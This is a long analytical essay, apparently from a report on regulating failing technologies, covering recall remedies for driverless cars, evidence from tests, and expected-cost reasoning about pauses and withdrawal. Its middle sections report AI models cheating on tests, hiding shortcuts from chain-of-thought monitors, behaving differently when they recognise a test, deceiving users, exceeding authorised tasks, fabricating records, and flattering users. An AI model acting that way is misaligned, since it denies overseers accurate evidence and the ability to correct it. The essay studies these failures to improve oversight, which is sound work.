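If such limits prevent 95% of encounters with deep water, flood failures will fall by about 95% even if the cars handle water no better than before. The limits did not prevent every encounter. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that by October Waymo said it had fixed the problem. A dry autumn would not test that claim, so a regulator could ask how often cars running the new software have encountered standing water,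 on the road or on a test track, and how often they stopped.

Installing new software gradually can test whether a repair works, because repaired and unrepaired cars drive in the same weather and past the same buses during the installation. If half the fleet had been repaired throughout the 12 days of the school-bus update, the old failure rate would have produced about three citations. Even if the repair did nothing, there would be a one in eight chance that all three went to unrepaired cars. A slower installation would give better evidence but leave faulty cars on the road for longer, which is hard to justify near schools.

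### Replays and unseen scenarios

Road tests put people at risk, so developers first test a repair on a computer. In a *replay*, engineers feed the new software the sensor recordings of an earlier failure and see what it decides. This works until the new software does something different from the old. If it keeps the car out of the closed lane that the old software entered, the rest of the recording is useless because the cameras filmed it from inside that lane. A simulator then has to generate what the car would see and how other drivers would respond, so the reliability of the test depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

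Replaying known failures can quickly expose a bad repair, but passing the replay is weak evidence that a repair is good. Suppose engineers replay all 13 entries from April and May, and the new software keeps out of the closed lanes every time. Software that recognises closures in general would do this, but so would software that engineers had adjusted until it handled only those 13 recordings. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 1, so the result doesn't help engineers tell which kind of software they have.

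The regulator therefore needs scenarios that the developer has not seen. The Phoenix cars had missed closure signs, and the Bay Area cars drove between cones. A repair tested only on recordings from Phoenix could have passed every replay and still failed on 18 May. An independent tester could vary the cone spacing, lighting, traffic and sign positions, and keep some combinations secret until the final test.

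Hard scenarios are much more informative than ordinary ones. Suppose the old software enters one closure in 500. It would get through 300 typical closures without an error 55% of the time, so a perfect score for the new software would show very little. Suppose instead that the tester builds 20 difficult layouts, and that the old software fails on 30% of such layouts. It would pass all 20 less than once in a thousand attempts, while a repair that cut the failure rate to 3% would pass all 20 about 54% of the time. A perfect score would therefore be nearly 700 times as likely with that repair as with the old software, which is far stronger evidence than 333,000 miles on the road would provide.

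That figure applies only to the kinds of layout in the test, and only if the 20 layouts are independent. If they are all versions of the same row of cones, they are closer to one test than to 20. A good score on hard layouts also doesn't give the failure rate on the road, which depends on how often cars meet such layouts. Simulation is best for rejecting bad repairs cheaply and deciding which repairs to test on the road.

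The tests should also check whether the repair has caused problems elsewhere. Waymo's June software gave construction zones more priority over other hazards and slowed cars that might be in one. The cars could have become worse at avoiding those other hazards, or slowed unnecessarily in fast traffic. The school-bus fault came from an update to another part of the software. A regulator can rerun the old tests alongside the new ones and ask how many times the repaired cars braked for closures that did not exist.

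The next step can be a road test with a person ready to take over. CBS News reports that Waymo is continuing to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Such tests can provide the miles needed for the repair calculation while limiting the danger, as long as the company counts it as a failure when a specialist intervenes to keep the car out of a closed lane. If the company counts only the times a car enters a closed lane, a repair that fixed nothing could appear to work because the specialist prevented every entry.

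### Inquiries into recall remedies

After a recall, the manufacturer must send NHTSA progress reports, which mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. Waymo's June recall was complete by that measure within two weeks. To find out whether a remedy works, NHTSA can open a *recall query*, an investigation of the recall itself.

US regulators opened a query into Waymo's school-bus recall in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that regulators will assess whether the remedy was adequate. They will also look for the causes of the later incidents, which matters because a remote worker's mistake and a software fault need different repairs.

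Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. This is weaker evidence that the repair failed than it seems, because the period after the remedy was much longer than the period before it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year later. If incidents had continued at the same rate, about 86% of them would have come after the remedy. If only 60% did, the monthly rate fell by roughly three quarters. School holidays and fleet growth would change these figures, so the agency needs to compare incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the new software.

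NHTSA had already faced a similar problem with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was new software with more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, citing its own early tests and crashes in cars that had the new software. The following month it told Tesla that it had identified 20 such crashes.

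Those crashes were a good reason to investigate, but the number alone isn't enough to tell whether the remedy worked. Twenty crashes would be a tenfold improvement if the old software would have led to 200 over the same distance, but no improvement if it would have led to 20. NHTSA therefore needed to know how far people had driven with Autopilot on, both before and after the update.

The notice that opened the query also raised a problem with the remedy's design. Tesla had said that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. A car could therefore count as repaired while that part was switched off. If a protection prevents 80% of failures but only half of drivers use it, failures fall by 40%, assuming that the drivers who use it are no more careful than the rest. A regulator should judge the remedy by the results across all the cars that received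 it, and look separately at the cars with the protection on to find out whether it would work if it were compulsory.

### Replacing the system

A developer may replace a faulty system instead of repairing it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

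Replacing a model counts as a feasible repair. So if GPT-6.2 does the same work with a tolerable failure rate, GPT-6.1 had a temporary shortfall, even though OpenAI never released a repaired version of it. But a replacement may differ from the old model in many ways, so the regulator can't assume it has kept the old model's strengths. The old model's failures are most useful as a list of things to test in the replacement.

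The best public evidence on the successor's behaviour comes from *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a set of tests by the security company Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest share of any model tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

This is good evidence that GPT-6.2 cheats less than its rivals in such scenarios. It is weak evidence that OpenAI has repaired GPT-6.1's problems, because no matching score for GPT-6.1 is public. GPT-6.2's rate of 0.8% would be a tenfold reduction if GPT-6.1 would have cheated in 8% of the same runs, but no change if the older model's rate would also have been 0.8%. Cheating also overlaps only partly with the problems that the Wall Street Journal reported, which were deceiving users and exceeding authorised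 tasks.

The number of scenarios also limits the evidence, because repeated runs of one scenario reveal little about how the model behaves in others. Even if a model never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from its intended use, it might still cheat in up to 11% of situations in that use, at 95% confidence. More new scenarios without cheating would lower that figure, but a thousand more runs of the same 25 would hardly change it.

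OpenAI could provide much better evidence, because it has both models. An independent tester could run them on the same set of new scenarios, including some based on GPT-6.1's failures. If GPT-6.1 exceeded its authorised tasks in 30 of 100 different scenarios and GPT-6.2 did so in three of them, that would be strong evidence that GPT-6.2 was much less prone to this failure. The regulator would still have to decide whether a 3% failure rate in difficult scenarios was low enough for the use it was considering.

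## Checking for improvement that is only apparent

A comparison like the one between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 is useful only if a lower failure rate in the test means fewer failures in use. Sometimes it doesn't, because a repair can hide a failure without fixing it, a model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a test can measure the wrong thing. A developer may then believe it has repaired a fundamental safety problem that is still there.

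### Repairs that hide the failure

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use another program, called a *monitor*, to search that text for signs of cheating. If training penalises a model for what it writes in this text, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by mentioning it less.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

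Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overstated the improvement. If the two percentages are shares of all shortcuts, for every 89 open and 11 hidden shortcuts before the penalty, there were about 35 open and 20 hidden ones after it. The total fell by 45%, but the number of hidden shortcuts rose by about three quarters. If the percentages are shares of all tasks, the result is worse. The model took more shortcuts overall after the penalty, unless it had openly discussed them in more than 41% of tasks before it.

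OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the model hide its intent. Google's safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says that the company avoids training directly against its monitors.

Such a policy may not be enough. In small experiments described in *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only for mentioning a form of cheating in their final output, and the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. Developers also break their own rules by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought of its model Claude Mythos Preview in about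 8% of training episodes, and this was at least its second such accident. A regulator should therefore ask for the training records as well as the policy.

A fall in safety alerts, like a fall in disengagements, may mean only that fewer problems are being detected. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that alerts about serious misbehaviour fell by almost 80% when Google's teams used Carbon for coding instead of the earlier Argon. If the monitor went from detecting 90% of misbehaviour to detecting 18%, alerts would fall by 80% with no change in the amount of misbehaviour. Google's policy on monitors makes this explanation less likely, and Carbon's rate of attempted cheating on a separate set of programming tasks was only 0.4%. But after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating was easy to see, the AI testing organisation METR warned that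 a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could itself be a reason for concern, because a model may have learned to evade detection.

A regulator can estimate what share of violations a monitor detects by testing it on records with known violations. In a British government simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19% of violations when it was given only a model's actions. It missed 51% when it was also given the model's full reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations look justified. If a developer started including the reasoning, detected violations would fall from 81 to 49 in every 100, an apparent improvement of 40%, even though the model had not changed.

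### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, described training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, in which a model secretly does something its user or developer would not want. A fall in covert actions after training of this kind is hard to interpret if the model has also become better at recognising tests. If *a* is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, then

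measured failure rate = *a* × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − *a*) × rate when it doesn't

Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of runs when it believes it is being tested and in 10% when it doesn't. If training raises *a*, the share of test runs in which the model believes it is being tested, from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate of covert action falls from 8.4% to 3.6%. In real use, where the model believes it is being tested only 5% of the time, the rate stays at 9.6%.

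To correct for this, the tester has to know *a*. The obvious measure, how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning, can be badly misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases, and the newer Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. But when the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

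A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studies 37 open models and treats detecting a test and changing behaviour in response as separate questions. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

A model that recognises a test may even behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

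The models wrote that they suspected a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. When a model correctly guessed that the test measured whether it respected warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test measured whether it resisted malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, probably because it mistook the warning for an attack.

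A regulator that relied on the test might therefore restrict a model for a failure that is much rarer in use. A later model could also appear to have fixed the problem without treating warnings any differently. If it guessed the aim correctly 90% of the time instead of 50%, its success rate would rise from 42% to 57%. Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests to real cases only approximately and tested only six models, but the gap was in the same direction for all six.

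One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs of test awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real use, but within 2.6 times the real rate in simulated deployments. However, newer models may recognize a test that earlier ones did not. OpenAI warns that models can detect even simulations built from real conversations, for example when a simulated software tool returns inconsistent results. A regulator should therefore measure test awareness again for each new model before comparing its results with the previous model's.

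### Tests that miss the problem

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. The new version flattered users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. It had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a trial before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable test and trial results.

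People often like flattery, so user approval can rise as the problem gets worse. A trial with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company later said that training for the update had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the problem.

Restoring the old version removed the excess flattery within days, so the flattery was a temporary shortfall. But a regulator could not have detected it from the test results. A new test could have revealed it, if OpenAI had designed one before the release in response to the testers' vague complaint.

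If a model can raise its test score by cheating, a developer could report a large improvement in ability when the model has mainly become better at finding the answers. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

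Before a regulator accepts a lower failure rate, it can ask for a sample of the runs that the model passed. If the model passed 20% of them by cheating or flattery, a reported failure rate of 5% is really 24%.

### What developers leave out

Even a good test doesn't help if the regulator sees only part of the result. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

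Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise disputed this. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired found that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators, that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted submitting a false report.

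In the first part of the recording, the crash looked like a human driver's mistake that a driverless car could hardly have avoided. The missing seconds showed a separate failure mode, in which the car misclassified the collision and moved when it should have stayed still. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change that behaviour. The repair may well have been simple, but a regulator that had seen only the first part of the recording would not have known it was needed.

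Other evidence reaches the regulator but not the public. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane and another vehicle struck it. Both drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports that a driver assistance system was on, but in both it blacked out the account of the crash, the software version and the operating area as confidential business information.

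An outside researcher would need those fields to look for a cause. The software version would show whether the two cars were running the same release, and whether Tesla has replaced it since. The operating area would show whether the system was operating where Tesla meant it to. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether the two stops came from one bug that Tesla has already fixed or from a lasting weakness in several releases.

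This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the regulator's judgement, though Tesla may have good commercial reasons for some of it and NHTSA can demand the details in confidence. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's more advanced system, FSD Supervised, in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. A regulator could protect most trade secrets and still publish a code for each software version, so anyone could see whether two crashes involved the same version.

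### Independent access and raw logs

Omissions like Cruise's are much harder when the regulator can see the raw records. It can check a random sample rather than read every log. If a developer has left something important out of 2% of its incident reports, a regulator that compares 150 randomly chosen reports with the original recordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one such omission. The regulator has to choose the sample itself, because a developer that wanted to hide something could pick 150 accurate reports.

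The system under investigation should have no way to alter the log, because models have fabricated records without telling the user. OpenAI's audits found such cases by using AI agents with large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Logs of conversations can also contain private information, which was one reason Anthropic's engineers were slow to find the bugs in Claude in 2025.

Independent testers can look for problems the developer doesn't want to find, but they often depend on the developer for access. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full reasoning of the model it was testing. Exame reports that the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. A regulator that makes access a condition of the licence can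 set the terms of that access before testing begins.

A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the developer has not seen the test, such as a secret construction-zone layout. Each use also reveals something about the test's contents, so the tester has to keep writing new tests.

### Making an unsafe submission a losing bet

With all these checks, the regulator is still trying to catch a developer that knows more than the regulator does. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose a rule that makes the developer act on what it knows. The developer pays an entry fee, and the test results determine how much it can earn from its licence. If the regulator sets these amounts correctly, a developer with an unsafe system expects to lose money and doesn't apply, while a developer with a safe one expects a profit.

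Suppose the tolerable level is just under 1 harmful reply per 100 difficult requests. The developer pays $1 million to enter a test of 300 secret requests. It receives a licence worth $20 million if the system gives no harmful reply, and nothing otherwise. The table shows the developer's prospects.

| True rate of harmful replies | Chance of passing | Expected profit after the fee |
|---|---|---|
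| 2% | 0.2% | −$950,000 |
| 1% | 4.9% | −$20,000 |
| 0.5% | 22% | $3.4 million |
| 0.1% | 74% | $13.8 million |

Without the fee, a developer whose system fails 1% of the time could keep resubmitting it and would pass after about 20 attempts on average. With the fee, each attempt loses the developer money on average. But the test also often turns away good systems. A developer whose system fails 0.5% of the time would lose its fee nearly four times out of five.

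Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can separate all safe systems from all unsafe ones only if the set of results that unsafe systems produce is a *credal set*, meaning that it is closed and convex. In practice, this means that a random mixture of two unsafe systems must also count as unsafe.

A single limit on the overall failure rate meets the condition, because mixing two systems that both fail too often can't produce one that doesn't. A checklist of separate limits often doesn't meet it. Suppose a service must fail on no more than 5% of English requests and no more than 5% of Spanish requests. One model fails on 8% of English requests and no Spanish ones, and another does the reverse. Neither model complies, but a service that sends each request to one of the two at random fails on 4% of requests in each language, so it does comply.

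Singh and colleagues regard this as a way around the rule because the developer has improved neither model, although users do get a lower worst-case failure rate. The greater difficulty is that the rule can also deter honest developers. If the payment depends on each test result separately, the mixture's expected payment is the average of the two models' payments. Any payments that make both models unprofitable therefore also make the mixture unprofitable, along with a single model that fails 4% of the time in both languages. The regulator has to either admit some unsafe systems or deter some safe ones, and Singh and colleagues suggest that a cautious regulator could choose the latter.

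The scheme also assumes that developers know their own failure rates and care only about expected profit from the licence. A start-up that would become far more valuable once approved might pay the fee even if it was unlikely to pass. The fee also doesn't protect against a model that can detect when it is being tested. If such a model gives harmful replies 0.1% of the time in the test and 5% in use, its developer can expect the $13.8 million profit in the last row.

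### Whether benchmarks can establish safety

Some researchers think no improvement in testing will solve the problem. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that regulators wrongly treat benchmarks like crash tests for cars. Engineers understand the forces in a crash well enough to expect that a car that protects its passengers at 100 kilometres per hour will also protect them at lower speeds. Nobody has a comparable theory of what determines a language model's answers, so a model that passes a test on one set of requests isn't guaranteed to pass on slightly different ones.

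To demonstrate this, they took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters and punctuation but not the meaning. They tested 11 models on all of them. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5% between wordings, and for Mixtral it varied by as much as 20%. In the median case, 11 of 45 pairwise comparisons were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about two.

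The experiment is good evidence that a benchmark score based on one wording is unreliable. It is weaker evidence against benchmarks in general, because a tester can use many wordings and report the average and the worst result. The worst result matters most when users are trying to get a harmful answer. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

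Testing a model on a random sample of real requests can put an upper bound on its failure rate, even without a theory of how the model works, but the bound applies only to requests like those in the sample. A benchmark is rarely a random sample of real use, and use changes after release. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore want audits of real-world outputs and compulsory human oversight for high-risk uses, with warnings to users for other uses.

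Field data can fill much of this gap, because real use contains requests, documents and mistakes that a tester didn't think of. They can also show how well a benchmark predicts failures. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the difference between test and real-world performance varied widely between models, so a regulator could not apply the same correction to every score.

But field data come too late to prevent the first failures, and severe failures may be too rare to measure, just as a repair may take too many miles of driving to test. A limited release can reduce the danger. Google is giving Carbon first to a small group of cyber defenders and plans to refine its safeguards before wider access. This should expose some failures while few people depend on the model, but it will provide much less evidence about how Carbon behaves with the general public, whose requests will be different and sometimes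 hostile.

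## Comparing the expected costs of continuing, restricting and withdrawing

A regulator often has to act before it knows whether a flaw can be repaired. It can still choose sensibly by estimating what each measure would cost if the problem is temporary and if it is fundamental, then weighting those costs by 1 − *p* and *p*, where *p* is the probability that the problem is fundamental.

The table gives illustrative costs for a driverless fleet over the next two years, in millions of dollars. The costs include injuries, lost service and the expense of the measure.

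| Measure | Cost if the shortfall is temporary | Cost if the problem is fundamental | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 20 | 2 + 18*p* |
| Restrict | 4 | 8 | 4 + 4*p* |
| Withdraw | 10 | 4 | 10 − 6*p* |

Continuing does little harm if a repair is on its way, but a great deal if the failures go on. Withdrawing the system is a serious mistake if the shortfall is temporary, because the city loses a service that would soon have been safe.

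Continuing has the lowest expected cost when *p* is below 1/7 (about 0.14), restricting when *p* is between 1/7 and 0.6, and withdrawing when *p* is above 0.6. A rough estimate of *p* is therefore often enough to choose between them. In the illustrative calculation for Waymo's closed-lane failures, *p* moved between 0.17 and 0.34 as the evidence came in, so with these costs, restricting would have been the right choice throughout.

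The costs also determine how strong new evidence must be to change the decision. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies a formula from signal detection theory, which sets thresholds for acting on uncertain evidence. A regulator should take the stricter of two measures if the likelihood ratio in favour of a fundamental problem exceeds

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (extra cost of the stricter measure if the shortfall is temporary) / (cost it saves if the problem is fundamental)

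If *p* is 0.4 before the new evidence, the threshold for restricting rather than continuing is 1.5 × 2/12, or 0.25, so the regulator should restrict unless the evidence favours a temporary shortfall by more than 4 to 1. To withdraw the fleet instead of restricting it, the regulator needs evidence that favours a fundamental problem by at least 1.5 × 6/4, or 2.25 to 1. A fixed standard, such as 5% statistical significance, would set the same threshold for both decisions.

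### The value of knowing the diagnosis

The *value of information* is the expected cost that a regulator saves by learning something before it decides. At a *p* of 0.4, restriction is the best choice, with an expected cost of $5.6 million. If the regulator could learn the true diagnosis first, it would let the fleet continue in the 60% of cases where the shortfall is temporary and withdraw it in the other 40%. The expected cost would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4, or $2.8 million. Perfect information is worth the difference between $5.6 million and $2.8 million, which is also $2.8 million, and the regulator should pay no more than that for any test.

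Real tests are worth much less. The table shows the value of a test that is equally accurate at diagnosing temporary shortfalls and fundamental problems.

| How often the test is right | Value at *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 70% | $40,000 |
| 80% | $560,000 |
| 90% | $1.68 million |
| 100% | $2.8 million |

The 70% test is almost useless because its result hardly changes what the regulator should do. If it points to a temporary shortfall, *p* falls to 0.22 and restriction is still best. If it points to a fundamental problem, *p* rises to 0.61 and withdrawal is only slightly better than restriction.

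Information is also worth less when the regulator is already nearly sure. Perfect information would save $800,000 at a *p* of 0.05 and $400,000 at 0.95, compared with a maximum of $3.2 million at 0.6. An expensive investigation makes most sense when the regulator is undecided between restriction and withdrawal.

### What moves the thresholds

The thresholds of 0.14 and 0.6 apply only to the costs in the first table. The next table shows how they change in four other situations. In each pair of costs, the first is for the temporary case.

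| Situation | Changed costs | Continue if *p* is below | Withdraw if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| The harm is irreversible | Continue 2 and 100, restrict 4 and 20 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Withdrawal is irreversible | Withdraw 20 and 4 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| The replacement is dangerous | Restrict 5 and 9, withdraw 13 and 7 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Harm to bystanders counts double | Continue 3 and 32, restrict 4 and 10 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

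#### Irreversible harm and irreversible decisions

If a software agent leaks patients' records, no repair can make them private again. Irreversible harm like this justifies acting on a much smaller *p*, partly because the regulator loses the chance to correct its mistake. Kaivanto traces this argument to a 1974 paper by the economists Arrow and Fisher about developing wilderness. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it can't restore the wilderness once it has built there. If the government expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving the land has an extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value*.

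In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) apply similar reasoning to technologies that nobody can scale back once they have spread. They recommend a cap on how fast a developer can expand, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more.

But greater uncertainty does not always justify greater caution. Gollier and colleagues studied harmful substances that build up over time and found that more scientific uncertainty calls for using less of the substance today only under particular assumptions about people's attitudes to risk or the possible risks themselves.

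A regulator's decision can also be irreversible. If withdrawal would bankrupt the developer and disperse its engineers, the city may never get the repaired service, so withdrawal becomes the best choice only at a higher *p*.

The cost of undoing an approval also matters. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, show that a regulator should block an activity in advance only if the activity has negative expected value and would be expensive enough to reverse later. If reversal is cheap, the regulator can allow the activity and stop it if it proves harmful. They warn that a company may deliberately make reversal more expensive, and suggest that Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp has made a break-up costlier. A driverless-taxi company could likewise make withdrawal more expensive by persuading a city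 to close bus routes that its cars can serve. A regulator that relies on reversal should therefore make sure that the old service keeps running.

#### Dangerous replacements

Restricting a system also exposes people to the risks of whatever replaces it. If human drivers took over the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet drove in October 2025, there would be about six more injury crashes a week, based on the injury-crash rates Waymo reports. Potter notes that Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

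The company made these comparisons itself, but outsiders can check much of the data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who could not think of any obvious crash data that Waymo was withholding. Lee would still prefer independent researchers to do some of the analysis, such as classifying the human crashes used for comparison.

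California's order let the cars keep operating on surface streets, the Los Angeles Times reports, so it avoided most of this harm. If 5% of the miles were on freeways and the safety gap were the same there, the order would add about one injury crash every three weeks nationwide once Waymo had extended the halt to other states. The number could be lower if some passengers still took a Waymo by a slower route.

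Withdrawing a medical AI system may leave patients with no diagnosis at all. Suppose a program that reads eye scans misses 100 of every 1,000 patients with a disease, while a specialist misses 50. In a hospital where specialists can read every scan, withdrawing the program prevents 50 missed cases. In a town without a specialist, withdrawing it adds 900 missed cases, because all 1,000 patients go undiagnosed. It could therefore be right to withdraw the program from the hospital but keep using it in the town.

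#### Risks that people did not accept

Many people think that a regulator should give more weight to risks imposed on bystanders, such as a construction worker in a closed lane, than to risks that passengers accept by choosing to ride in a driverless taxi. The last row of the table counts harm to bystanders twice, which lowers the threshold for restriction from 0.14 to 0.04. It assumes that, if the problem is fundamental, this harm accounts for 12 of the total cost of 20 from continuing and 2 of the total cost of 8 from restricting.

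The regulator has to apply the same weight to bystanders injured by the human drivers who would replace the fleet. Those drivers also hit pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, so doubling the weight on bystanders can make withdrawal look worse if the fleet is safer for pedestrians. Some would reject these weights because they consider an injury equally bad for a passenger and a bystander. A regulator that agrees could instead set a maximum risk for any bystander and choose the measure with the lowest expected cost that stays below it.

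### Why present danger can justify a pause

Until a repair is ready, the system fails at its present rate whichever diagnosis is correct. If a fleet causes $500,000 of expected harm a week and a pause would cost $200,000 a week, the pause saves a net $300,000 a week whatever the value of *p*.

California's restriction is an example of this reasoning. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles acted after the construction-zone entries near Burlingame and a separate incident on 6 November 2026, when a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The department could find an imminent hazard without knowing whether Waymo could eventually repair the fault. A freeway ban covers both failure modes, whereas a ban on driving near construction zones would not have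 prevented the incident with the police vehicles.

The diagnosis matters much more for how long the pause should last. The pause will cost $2 million if a repair works after ten weeks. If no repair ever works, it will cost $10.4 million a year and leave passengers and staff waiting for a service that won't return. If ending the service permanently would cost a one-time $4 million to compensate staff and arrange other transport, withdrawal would be cheaper than any pause longer than 20 weeks.

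A regulator with no useful estimate of *p* can still set a sensible limit by pausing the fleet for 20 weeks and withdrawing it if there is still no working repair. At worst, the pause and the withdrawal will cost $4 million each, and the total will be twice the cost of the best decision in hindsight. If the repair arrives within 20 weeks, the pause will have been the cheapest option.

A fleet paused for a temporary shortfall can return to the same roads once the shortfall is fixed. If the problem is fundamental, the regulator has to choose between withdrawing the cars and permanently restricting them to places where they don't meet the hazard.

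### When nobody can estimate the probabilities

Expected-cost reasoning is harder to defend when both *p* and the costs are guesses. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established statistics for measuring them. Regulators of the most advanced AI models often have neither a known set of harms nor established statistics. Kaivanto argues that such models have too many possible uses for anyone to credibly estimate the cost of mistakenly allowing or blocking them.

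Suppose a fundamental problem could cause a catastrophe, so that continuing would cost 1,000 and restriction 300, while the other costs stay the same. Continuing now has the lowest expected cost only if *p* is below 0.3%, and withdrawal has the lowest if *p* is above 2%. Few regulators could say confidently whether *p* was 0.1% or 5%.

#### The case for precaution

Many people would apply the precautionary principle here, though it has more than 20 versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Kaivanto shows that this version is compatible with weighing expected costs. The strictest version forbids an activity until scientists show that it will do no harm, a standard that no test record could meet.

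A more precise rule is *maximin*, which means choosing the measure whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no estimate of *p*. With the original costs, the worst outcomes are 20 for continuing, 8 for restriction and 10 for withdrawal, so maximin favours restriction. In the catastrophe example, the corresponding figures are 1,000, 300 and 10, so it favours withdrawal.

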